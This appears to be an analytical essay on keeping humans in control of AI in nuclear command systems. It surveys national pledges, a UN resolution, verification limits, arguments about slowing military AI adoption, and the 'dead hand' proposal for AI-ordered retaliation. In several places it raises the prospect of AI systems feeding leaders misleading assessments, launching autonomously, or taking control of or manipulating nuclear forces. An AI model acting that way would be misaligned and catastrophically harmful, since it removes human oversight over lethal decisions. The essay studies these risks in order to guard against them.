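In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, which includes orders to stop. The Trump administration's report to the 2026 NPT conference promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and it probably is, but the new pledge omits the phrase "all actions critical to". The change could be read as extending the pledge to minor actions,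 or as requiring only one person somewhere in the process of informing the President.

Congress took a narrower approach in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It made it American policy that AI must not weaken the existing principle that "positive human actions" are required to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A positive action is presumably something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so silence could not count as consent. On that reading, having a human on the loop would not satisfy the principle for a launch. But the principle covers only the execution of a decision, so it does not apply to the AI-written assessment. Congress also only stated a policy, which is weaker than barring the Pentagon from spending money on a particular kind of system.

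The United States once tried to get other governments to adopt the wide pledge. The original 2023 draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines, proposed that governments adopt the commitment in the 2022 paper. Kimball points out that the current version omits this sentence. The omission did not withdraw Washington's own pledge, but it means that endorsing the declaration does not commit a state to anything on nuclear weapons.

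The broader wording reappeared in 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action" from a military AI summit in Seoul. The United States, the UK, France and Pakistan endorsed the document, but China did not. The next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, won less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles, according to ThePrint.

### Russia, China, Pakistan and the two silent states

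Russia's pledge is hard to place on this scale. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, the Russian government says that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. "The field of nuclear weapons" is broader than anything the Western states have promised, and could include warning, planning and even maintenance. But "a decisive role" is a weak commitment, since people can play one while machines perform many of the field's tasks without approval. It is unclear whether Russia would regard the AI-written assessment as a breach.

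Russia told the UN in December 2024 that it considered human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, along with terms such as "explainability", because international law does not clearly define them. This objection looks somewhat self-serving, since vagueness is as much a reason to define a term as to avoid it, and "a decisive role" is no clearer. The complaint is still accurate. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that each country has its own understanding of human control, which may mean a human in the loop, on the loop or something else, and that states have yet to specify which actions it covers.

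Pakistan uses the term "meaningful human control", which Russia rejects. It told the UN that it supports such control over decisions on nuclear use, and it urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. A government can support a principle without describing its own practice, but Pakistan's endorsement of the Seoul text goes a little further.

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Neither principle would have protected the leader who acted on the AI-written assessment from a bad assessment. She would be responsible for the strike however little she understood about it, and software that writes assessments is not a weapons system in the ordinary sense.

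Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so a public pledge about controlling them would be awkward. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers have standing orders, but the law is still closer to a threat of automatic retaliation than to a promise of human control.

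### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly first addressed AI in nuclear command in late 2025, with a resolution that Mexico drafted, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of their command, control and communications systems, with or without AI. This is wider than the 2022 pledge of the three Western states because it applies to whole systems, including the radar filter that deletes false returns, and has no exception for actions that a government considers uncritical.

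The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies that affirm human control, put it into practice, and establish that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should voluntarily tell relevant forums how they implement this, as far as national security allows. The Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on its agenda for the following year. Such resolutions do not bind states, and Mexico emphasised that this one would create no new body or process and cost nothing.

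The Assembly explains in the preamble that it worries AI could distort decisions, leave less time to respond and produce false or misleading outputs, which could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. It also takes note of the Biden-Xi statement and of the French and British pledge.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Despite both acknowledgements, no nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the UK and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained (RSIS, 2026). All seven states that had pledged human control therefore declined to support a resolution demanding it. Some states without nuclear weapons also opposed the text, including Argentina and Burundi, which were among the eight opponents in the earlier vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament (Reaching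 Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

Russia explained its opposition in the committee, according to the machine-made record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate considered it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider strategic balance, which he thought nuclear-armed states should discuss mainly among themselves. He also thought the resolution was premature because states had not agreed on what AI is or what human control means, so any commitments would be "speculative" and open to different readings.

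The three Western nuclear states jointly explained their votes on the nuclear texts in *Explanation of vote* (France, 2025). The United States also made its own statement on 3 November, which did not discuss the nuclear AI resolution. It was blunter about a companion resolution on military AI in general, objecting that it could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The same worry may explain the American vote on the nuclear AI resolution. It does not explain the British and French votes very well, since neither country voted against the companion resolution. But the nuclear AI resolution asks for more than the three states promised in 2022, and a demand covering whole systems would make most defence ministries cautious.

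In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's explanation for abstaining partly resembles Russia's. Its delegate said that humans would decide on nuclear use but that concepts in the text lacked a common interpretation. He added that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Ballawar interprets the abstention as a demand for a more inclusive process. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities.

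Even some supporters criticized the resolution. Switzerland thought it paid too little attention to the issues specific to human control of nuclear weapons, and abstained on a preamble paragraph that seemed to confuse general digital risks with those of AI. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to attract the nuclear-weapon states, which still did not support it.

The lack of definitions is the most substantial of these objections. It has some force against the Assembly's demand, since a state cannot tell exactly what it would have to do to comply. It is much weaker against the rest of the resolution, because publishing a national policy would require each government to say what it means by human control, and the proposed talks are meant to produce the common understanding that Russia and India find missing. States will probably never agree on definitions if they refuse to start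 talks without them.

### Few talks, and a demand for a treaty

The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended in May without consensus, as the previous two had, and so missed a chance to turn some of the separate pledges into a common text. Kimball reports that the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States) forced the removal of passages committing them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The American and Russian statements on human control therefore exist only in national reports, which a later government can rewrite.

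The nuclear-armed states seem to have done little to act on these promises. In July the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement human control. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, made a similar complaint in September and urged Presidents Trump and Xi to open talks on AI in nuclear weapons systems at their summit that month. The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, but it is unclear whether it will cover nuclear command. The European Leadership Network wants the five recognised nuclear powers to use their own forum, the P5 process, to discuss human control and how to treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems.

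In autumn 2026, the First Committee adopted a Japanese resolution that noted the failed NPT conference and called on the nuclear-weapon states to fulfil their disarmament obligations. According to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), 150 countries voted in favour. China, Russia and North Korea were among the seven against, and the United States and France were among the 25 that abstained.

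People outside government have asked for much stronger commitments. In July 2026, a meeting of more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and AI company experts issued the Rome Declaration, formally the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The declaration calls for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and for a rule that no automated system may ever make the final decision to launch.

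Negotiators would still have much to settle. Hardly anyone favours reckless integration, and the declaration does not define it. The treaty's purpose would be to maintain "meaningful human control", the term Russia refuses to accept in international agreements. The rule about the final decision is clear, but it is as narrow as the Biden-Xi statement and would permit the AI-written assessment.

Other parts of the declaration don't mention that assessment but might do more to address it. The participants want states to lengthen decision time and move away from launch on warning, which would give a leader more chance to question what she reads. They also ask for fail-safe reviews, in which each state examines whether a person or an AI system could take control of or manipulate its nuclear forces.

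A treaty would take years, and the European Leadership Network suggests smaller steps in the meantime. Its model is the Vienna Document, under which European states and their partners exchange military information and announce major exercises in advance. An equivalent for AI could begin with voluntary exchanges about national principles of human control, notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and an agreed way to communicate about AI incidents.

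### Whether anyone could check

A promise about software is much harder to verify than a promise about missiles. Kimball wants a freeze on strategic launchers partly because states could verify it fairly easily from a distance. A satellite can photograph a new missile silo, but it cannot show whether an officer checks each threat assessment before the software sends it to senior leaders.

Inspections would not necessarily help. To prove that people control its warning system, a state might have to reveal what the system can detect, how fast it works and where it is weak, which would help an enemy plan a first strike. Su and colleagues describe nuclear command systems as opaque and very different from country to country, so inspectors would also have no standard design to look for. A state could also change the system's settings soon after the inspectors left.

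Even if inspectors could watch everything for a year, and saw an officer press "approve" several thousand times, they would still need to know whether she had judged the assessments or just let them through, and how much judgement the pledge required. Without an agreed definition of control, they would have no clear standard to check against, which is the best argument for Russia's position.

The wide pledge is harder to verify than the narrow one because it covers far more people and systems. But the narrow pledge concerns a decision that no leader has faced since 1945, so a violation might become visible only during a nuclear war.

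One reply is that a pledge can be useful even if no foreign government can verify it, because it affects the state that makes it. For example, the Pentagon's planned software for detecting space and missile threats must have a mode in which an alert can trigger the next step automatically. A member of Congress can ask how this fits with the pledge to keep a human in the loop for informing the President, and an officer writing the requirements can ask the same before anyone builds the system. If the United States had made only the narrow pledge, the Pentagon could simply answer that the President still decides.

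Section 1638 gives such questions some weight because the Pentagon depends on Congress for its money. The American pledge has also survived a change of administration, although diplomacy on the Political Declaration stalled under the second Trump administration. This is evidence that the wording lasts, but not that anyone follows it. Kimball therefore proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. Even a report that leaves out a system's weaknesses can commit a government to a specific account of who checks what, which a legislator or whistleblower could later show to be false.

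The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly violated it on an enormous scale, while the United States eventually made violations a crime under its own law. A nuclear AI pledge without verification would probably have similarly uneven effects. It could change what a state's own planners and lawyers allow, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

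## The argument that people should set the pace of military technology

The argument that people should set the pace of military AI is about how quickly armed forces develop and adopt the technology, which usually takes years. "Pace" can also mean how quickly a system acts once they have it, which in a nuclear crisis may be a matter of minutes or seconds. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) treats these as separate dangers, and a state can get into trouble with either one alone. An air force could spend twenty years testing a system that then acts too fast for anyone to follow, or it could rush a slow planning tool into service after six months with hardly any testing.

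This argument is also separate from the 2026 calls to slow development of the most advanced AI in general. Those calls are about what AI companies train and release, whereas the military argument is about what armed forces put into use. Many nuclear-relevant systems, such as a radar filter, don't need the most advanced models. A defence ministry could still rush existing software into its warning system if the companies slowed down, or wait if they didn't. The two questions are connected because, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out, civilian concerns drive most AI work today. Faster progress at the companies gives armed forces more technology to choose from and more reason to worry about what their rivals have.

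### The argument in five steps

Nobody seems to have set out the argument about military technology in full. The closest text is probably Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay from North Dakota's public university system. Its author calls the path of military automation "a human choice, not fated nor inevitable" and wants the Pentagon to slow down programmes that displace human skill and decision-making. But the essay is mainly about cyberattacks and says little about nuclear weapons. Together with warnings from other former defence officials, it suggests an argument like this:

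1. The fact that engineers can build something is no reason to field it.
2. The speed and direction of military technology result from human choices.
3. Fielding a system before people understand it creates a risk that is unacceptable where nuclear weapons are concerned.
4. Institutions are able to slow or redirect the adoption of military technology.
5. So people should set the pace, and human oversight should hold until autonomy has earned its place.

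The first premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't prove much, because hardly anyone thinks an army should field a machine merely because it can. Supporters usually argue that the machine would be useful or that a rival will field it first. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, want the United States to lead in developing AI that makes lethal decisions independently, and even they insist on distinguishing "we should not do it" from "we cannot do it".

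The premise is still a useful reminder when adopting technology has become a habit. The Dakota Digital Academy author attended four Pentagon war games about future technology and found that the value of speed was taken for granted, although war games are supposed to test such assumptions.

### Does technology follow its own course?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies then adapt to it. In its strong version, nobody's decision matters much, because if one inventor or country holds back, another will soon take the same step. The invention of the telephone is some evidence for this. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones without either of them. Military competition also pushes countries to develop new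 technology, because a country that holds back may lose a war.

Critics of determinism reply that ideas, laws and accidents often determine which possible technologies people develop, and when. Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives the example of mechanised sawmills. The technology existed and would have made money, but English investors avoided it for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned it.

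The Dakota Digital Academy essay similarly traces the military preference for speed to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The pilot who completes the cycle first usually wins. Prioritizing speed made sense for a lone pilot whose aircraft had no network connection and whose loyalty nobody doubted. The armed forces then applied the same idea to networks in which one intruder might corrupt many machines at once. If this history is right, today's demand for speed began as a solution to a specific problem in the 1970s and 1980s, and officers could revise it because it is not technologically inevitable.

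Military AI may also fail to arrive on schedule even when everyone wants it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that AI does well in business because companies have plentiful data, many chances to practise and laws that everyone must follow, while war offers much less of all three. The article jokingly predicts that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away. Its scepticism already looks dated for intelligence analysis and planning, since the United States used AI for both in its recent war with Iran. The argument is more persuasive about nuclear war because nobody has practised it.

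Strong determinism therefore looks false, but this helps the argument less than it seems to, because the second premise is only that people cause the pace of military technology. The pace could result entirely from human choices without any person or government being able to choose it, just as drivers cause a traffic jam that none of them chose. Whether anyone can control the pace depends on the fourth premise and on what rivals do.

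Belief in technological determinism can also help make it true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". A minister who thinks autonomous weapons are inevitable has little reason to negotiate about them. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* makes this criticism about military AI and adds that companies selling AI have an obvious interest in its success. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* likewise urges readers to resist the idea that war fought by AI agents is inevitable.

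### Fielding a system before anyone understands it

The third premise draws most on the work of Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, he predicts that complex and opaque new technologies will produce accidents, unexpected interactions and sabotage, so the American national security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates. Having better weapons than rivals may deter attacks, but it doesn't prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to copy new technologies soon after they appear, and may spend less on safety. Danzig thinks nobody can reliably estimate the resulting risks.

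Scharre describes the rushed testing of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called a vortex ring state, but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 this condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. There seems to have been no race with another country to build such an aircraft, so a treaty that ended competition between states would not necessarily end hasty fielding.

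Armed forces tolerate a lot of accidents. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents caused nearly 32% of all deaths in the force. An air force can learn from a crash because investigators find the cause and engineers fix it, which makes the remaining aircraft safer. If the first serious accident is a wrongful nuclear launch, there may be no chance to learn from it. The third premise depends on that possibility as much as on the number of people a nuclear weapon would kill.

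*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas raised a similar problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence research programme. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable because people use it and repair it. Programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Nobody could realistically test a missile-defence system before its first real war. It would have to work in that war, which might last 30 to 90 minutes, against missiles and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know beforehand.

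Parnas's objection also applies to AI that analyses nuclear warnings, because its developers have so little real data. Su and colleagues warn that errors are especially dangerous when such a system is immature or poorly tested. But nobody has tested the existing combination of officers, radars and conventional software in a real nuclear attack either. If the premise rules out everything that people do not fully understand, it also rules out the present system. It makes more sense as the comparative claim that a state should not replace a system it understands fairly well with one it understands much less.

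Shanahan writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. The weak form of the principle holds that uncertainty about a grave danger is no excuse for failing to take precautions, while the strong form prohibits an activity until it has been shown to be safe. Shanahan seems closer to the weak form. He does not want to halt adoption, and he expects AI to be very useful for weapon safety and scientific research. He wants detailed studies of how AI could influence nuclear decisions, including deliberate attempts to make the systems fail, and prohibitions if the studies show that the dangers are serious enough. He also admits that no current model or simulation can capture how the whole nuclear command enterprise would behave in a real crisis, so some uncertainty would remain even after such studies.

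The main objection is that delay has risks too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that software which recognises a missile launch sooner could give a leader more time to think. It describes an early period in which people trust a new technology too much, followed by a "trust gap" in which the technology works better than they believe. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading weapons to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, which probably made their army less effective.

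New conventional weapons can also make a state less dependent on nuclear ones. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how the United States developed precision weapons, stealth and better sensors in the 1970s and 1980s to help NATO stop a Soviet tank attack without relying on an increasingly implausible threat of nuclear escalation. Similar weapons helped win the 1991 ground war against Iraq in 100 hours. If the Pentagon had adopted these weapons later, NATO might have relied on nuclear threats for longer.

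Caution can therefore mean waiting or going ahead, depending on the probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the present warning system has a 10 in a million chance per year of causing a wrongful launch. New software would reduce this to 1 in a million if it works as hoped, but raise it to 200 in a million if it has a hidden flaw. Two years of either trials or real use would reveal whether it has the flaw. Over those two years, waiting for the trials adds 18 in a million to the total risk if the software is good, while fielding it immediately adds 380 in a million if it is flawed.

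If there is a 20% chance of a flaw, the expected risk from waiting is 14.4 in a million ($0.8 \times 18$) and the expected risk from fielding immediately is 76 in a million ($0.2 \times 380$), so the state should wait. If the chance is only 2%, the risks are about 17.6 and 7.6 in a million, and the state should field the system immediately. The break-even point is a chance of about 4.5%. If Danzig is right that nobody can estimate such risks reliably, nobody can know whether a real system is above or below that point. Still, waiting is better over most of the range, because a flawed system can do far more harm than a good one can prevent.

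The state could also reduce the disadvantages of waiting by running the new software alongside the old, so that operators can compare the two while still relying on the old system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends gaining experience in low-stakes settings such as maintenance. This would help answer the objection that people never come to understand a technology they refuse to use, although using software for maintenance teaches them little about how software will behave in a nuclear attack.

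### Whether institutions can hold a weapon back

Hill and Gerras say that moral objections have a "dismal record" of limiting the development of weapons. They think states do better at governing a weapon after it has spread, especially when both rivals have it. They also say Russia and China will want autonomous military AI because both countries fear the United States, their working-age populations are shrinking, and their rulers fear their own armed forces.

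Some well-known cases support doubts that people can control the pace of military technology. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, but both sides used gas extensively in the First World War. Scharre notes that Germany became interested in gas partly because it feared French work on it, and that the result was more suffering on both sides without much military advantage for either. The Soviet Union also breached the Biological Weapons Convention. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* points out that autonomous weapons are still under no global control despite repeated UN warnings.

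States abandoned other weapons or never built them. According to Maas's *Paths Untaken*, the United States abandoned a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the United States, the UK and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons for spreading radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. Maas says his wider survey contains about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further analysis.

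Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember only the weapons that exist. That seems right, but his list could also lead readers to overestimate it. States may have dropped some of these weapons because they were not worth having. Teller's bomb, for example, had no obvious sensible target. Russia has also announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile of its own, so that weapon did not stay abandoned. Maas accepts that motives varied and included cost, infighting and doubts about whether the technology would work. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public pressure in only a few cases.

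Given these mixed motives, Hill and Gerras's claim about *moral* objections still largely holds, but the fourth premise doesn't depend on moral objections. A budget office that cancels a dangerous weapon to save money has still stopped it. A more serious problem is that states may show restraint mainly when a weapon is not very useful, in which case the record is weak evidence of how they would treat a technology that generals badly want.

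Maas expects restraint over AI to be harder than in many past cases. Restraint was easier when a technology needed long and uncertain development with nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public hated it. AI in general mostly lacks these features, but nuclear command systems have one of them, because a single government controls what goes into each country's systems. Slowing the adoption of AI should therefore be easier there than in the armed forces as a whole. The exception is the intelligence software around those systems, which often comes from the civilian market.

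At least one encouraging example comes from the nuclear forces themselves. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the United States decided not to pursue an uncrewed nuclear bomber in its B-21 programme. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, said that he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. The United States made this decision while Russian sources were speculating about uncrewed nuclear bombers.

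However, slow development does not guarantee good testing. Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter. It took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. Institutions therefore mostly need to control the order of events, so that testing comes before fielding. They can do this when they take it seriously. Scharre mentions the US Navy's submarine force, whose rigorous procedures give it an extremely low accident rate. Software for nuclear forces would need a comparably rigorous programme. In 2019 the RAND Corporation found that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe, though the Pentagon announced improvements two years later.

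### What if the other side does not wait?

Even a government that can control its own programmes may think that doing so is too risky. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to become safer make other states less safe. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' autonomous machines could make decisions faster than its own human-machine teams, "even if they're bad".

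A simple game shows when this objection works. Two states each choose either to adopt a new military AI system or to restrain themselves. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better for the state that gets them.

| Outcome for one state | Original game | Less gain from adopting alone | Also less loss from restraining alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
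| It adopts alone | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both adopt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by adopting whether or not its rival does. If the rival shows restraint, the state gets 4 by adopting and 3 by showing restraint. If the rival adopts, the state gets 1 by adopting and 0 by showing restraint. Both states therefore adopt and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Financial markets face similar problems, but their regulators can halt trading for everyone, and no regulator has that power over nuclear-armed states.

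Restraint can be easier to sustain when the states face the same choice every year. Suppose that if either state adopts, the other adopts from then on. The state that adopts first gains 1 point that year and loses 2 points in every later year, so restraint is the better choice as long as each year matters to the state at least a third as much as the year before. But this works only if each state can see what the other has done, and software is very hard to verify.

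In the second version, adopting alone yields only 2. Restraint is better if the rival restrains itself (3 instead of 2), but adopting is still better if the rival adopts (1 instead of 0). The choice therefore depends on trust. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The third version keeps this change and also raises the value of restraining alone to 1.5. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does, so the states don't need trust or a treaty.

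That result requires both changes. If restraining alone yielded 1.5 but adopting alone still yielded 4, each state would want to adopt when it expected the other to restrain.

Adopting a system alone may be worth less to a state than it appears. If the system is unreliable, much of the danger falls on the state that adopts it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore argues that states can reduce the risks from AI in their own nuclear forces through restraint, without waiting for an agreement. Any lead may also be short, since rivals copy what works. Su and colleagues describe a further danger, that a rival afraid of falling behind might switch to launch on warning. That would leave the adopter less safe than before.

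How much a state loses by holding back when its rivals do not depends heavily on its second-strike capability. A state whose submarines can survive any attack loses less if its rival gets a faster warning system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that states with more confidence in their second strike will take fewer dangerous risks with AI, and that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. A state can also change how much it stands to lose, for example by giving up its silo-based missiles, an option that *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* mentions without endorsing.

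Which version of the game applies therefore depends on the system. AI that filters a state's own warning data offers little advantage over a rival, and its mistakes could start a war that destroys the state using it. For a state with secure submarines, this probably falls near the third version. AI that finds the rival's submarines is closer to the original game because it might give its owner a real advantage and leave the other side exposed, so the competition objection is much stronger. The objection is stronger still for rulers who want autonomous weapons because they distrust their own officers, since they would benefit from not relying on those officers whatever the rival does.

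Leaders act on the payoffs they believe in, which may not be the real ones. Scharre argues that talk of an "AI arms race" is both inaccurate and dangerous. Under one common definition, an arms race involves defence spending that grows by more than 10% a year, whereas AI research and development took about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. That figure is old, and spending is not a very good test because software can be dangerous without being expensive. Scharre argues more convincingly that officials who believe they are in a race may skip tests to win it, and may persuade their rivals to do the same.

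### From pace to oversight

If all four premises are true and competition leaves room for restraint, then people should decide when to field nuclear-relevant systems and should usually test them first. It does not follow that human oversight should be the default.

Deciding how fast to adopt military technology is separate from deciding whether a person must approve what it does. A government could spend five years testing an autonomous warning system, hold public hearings, answer every objection, and then let the system act without human supervision or approval. Another government could buy every new AI tool in the week it appears, with nobody setting the pace, and still require an officer to approve each action the tools propose.

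The missing premise is that, while people understand a system poorly, requiring a person's approval makes wrongful nuclear use less likely than letting the system act alone. With this premise, the case for the default is fairly straightforward, because requiring human approval until there is evidence to support autonomy would keep the risk lower. Without it, the third premise supports keeping a poorly understood system out of service, but has no bearing on who should approve its actions once it is in use.

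The Dakota Digital Academy essay offers one reason to believe the missing premise. It argues that people are harder to corrupt all at once than networked machines. When Afghan soldiers turned on American troops, each attack was a local disaster, whereas a cyberattack could turn a whole fleet of drones against their own side. People also lose skills they no longer practise, and armed forces retire the equipment that needed those skills, so removing human approval later may be easier than restoring it. But the essay still accepts that where speed is critical, the armed forces must risk using highly automated systems.

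Danzig's position is harder to reconcile with the default. He largely agrees with the third premise about the danger of new technologies, yet he concludes that keeping humans in the loop is "of little and declining benefit". He would put more effort into limiting the damage when systems fail and working with opponents to prevent accidents. If he is right, a state could have excellent reasons to adopt military AI slowly and still get very little protection from having an officer approve the AI's actions.

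## The argument that warning times are too short for people

A person's approval protects least when she has no time to think before giving it. Some defence analysts conclude that, for the fastest attacks, a state should let a machine respond without asking. At full strength, their argument runs like this:

1. New weapons arrive sooner than old ones, or sensors detect them later, so leaders have only minutes to judge a warning.
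2. A leader who cannot judge the warning in that time will either miss the deadline or approve whatever the screen shows.
3. If she misses the deadline, the enemy may destroy her weapons or kill everyone who could order their use, and an enemy who expects this has a reason to strike first.
4. If she approves without thinking, her approval catches no errors.
5. A machine could carry out within seconds a response that she chose calmly months earlier.

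If these claims are true, a design with human approval cannot do the job. That is half of what proponents of autonomy must prove when human oversight is the default. They must also show that the machine does not make a wrongful launch more likely.

### An automated response for the United States

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks, that a president might eventually be unable to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order in time. They point out that Soviet bombers needed hours to reach America in the 1950s, while land-based missiles later needed about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. They expect stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, to shorten the time further.

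Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the President would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it, and order that response. Lowther and McGiffin stress that this goes beyond the Soviet Perimeter system, because the machine would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack. The launch would be autonomous, since the President would have approved only the options.

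The proposal is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States "may need" such a system, and that their main concern is the lack of any plan for shrinking decision time. They also discuss three alternatives:

- The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, for instance by moving its land-based missiles around on roads and railways. It would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders before it responded.
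- It could improve its intelligence about enemy preparations and strike first when an attack seemed imminent.
- It could station missiles close to its rivals, so that their leaders had equally little time and might agree to arms control.

They admit that AI cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program can learn the board game Go. They think AI is best suited to helping people detect an attack and match a planned option to it, which would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". The AI they consider most feasible therefore seems too weak to solve the problem of short warning times.

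O'Brien (2019) replied in the same magazine a month later, in *Whither Skynet?*, that the threats are mostly old. Soviet submarines could have fired cruise missiles at Washington from off the coast during the Cold War, and the Poseidon torpedo cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. But O'Brien more or less concedes that Washington was and still is vulnerable to cruise missiles, and an old problem may still need a solution.

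His objection to the machine itself is stronger. Go players can see every stone on the board, but in a war the enemy feeds false data to sensors and attacks the satellites and networks that carry their readings. An automated system that treats the loss of data as a sign of attack could start a nuclear war by mistake. If its designers make it tolerate such losses, it may recognise a real attack no sooner than the people it replaces.

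Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, also rejected the proposal. *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020) reports that he told a conference he had read the claim that America needed such a system, and his immediate answer was "No. We do not."

### Where the thirty minutes go

How much time people have depends on how long every other step takes. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a minute-by-minute timeline for an American launch on warning of a Russian attack. Blair, a former missile launch officer, was a persistent critic of launch on warning.

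| Step | Minutes after Russian launch |
|---|---|
| Satellite detects the rocket's heat | 1 |
| Warning teams report how confident they are | 4 |
| Staff notify the President and call advisers into a conference | 4–9 |
| STRATCOM's commander briefs the President | 9–10 |
| President deliberates | 10–17 |
| President gives the order and proves his identity | 17–17.5 |
| Pentagon writes and sends the launch order | 18–20 |
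| Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | 20–22 |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 |
| Russian warheads begin to explode | 27–30 |

Blair estimates that the President gets about seven minutes, though The Japan Times (2017) reported him as allowing at most ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves the President "at best 2-3 minutes", probably because he allows more time for the other steps. All three estimates concern ordinary ballistic missiles, so leaders would have very little time even without hypersonic weapons.

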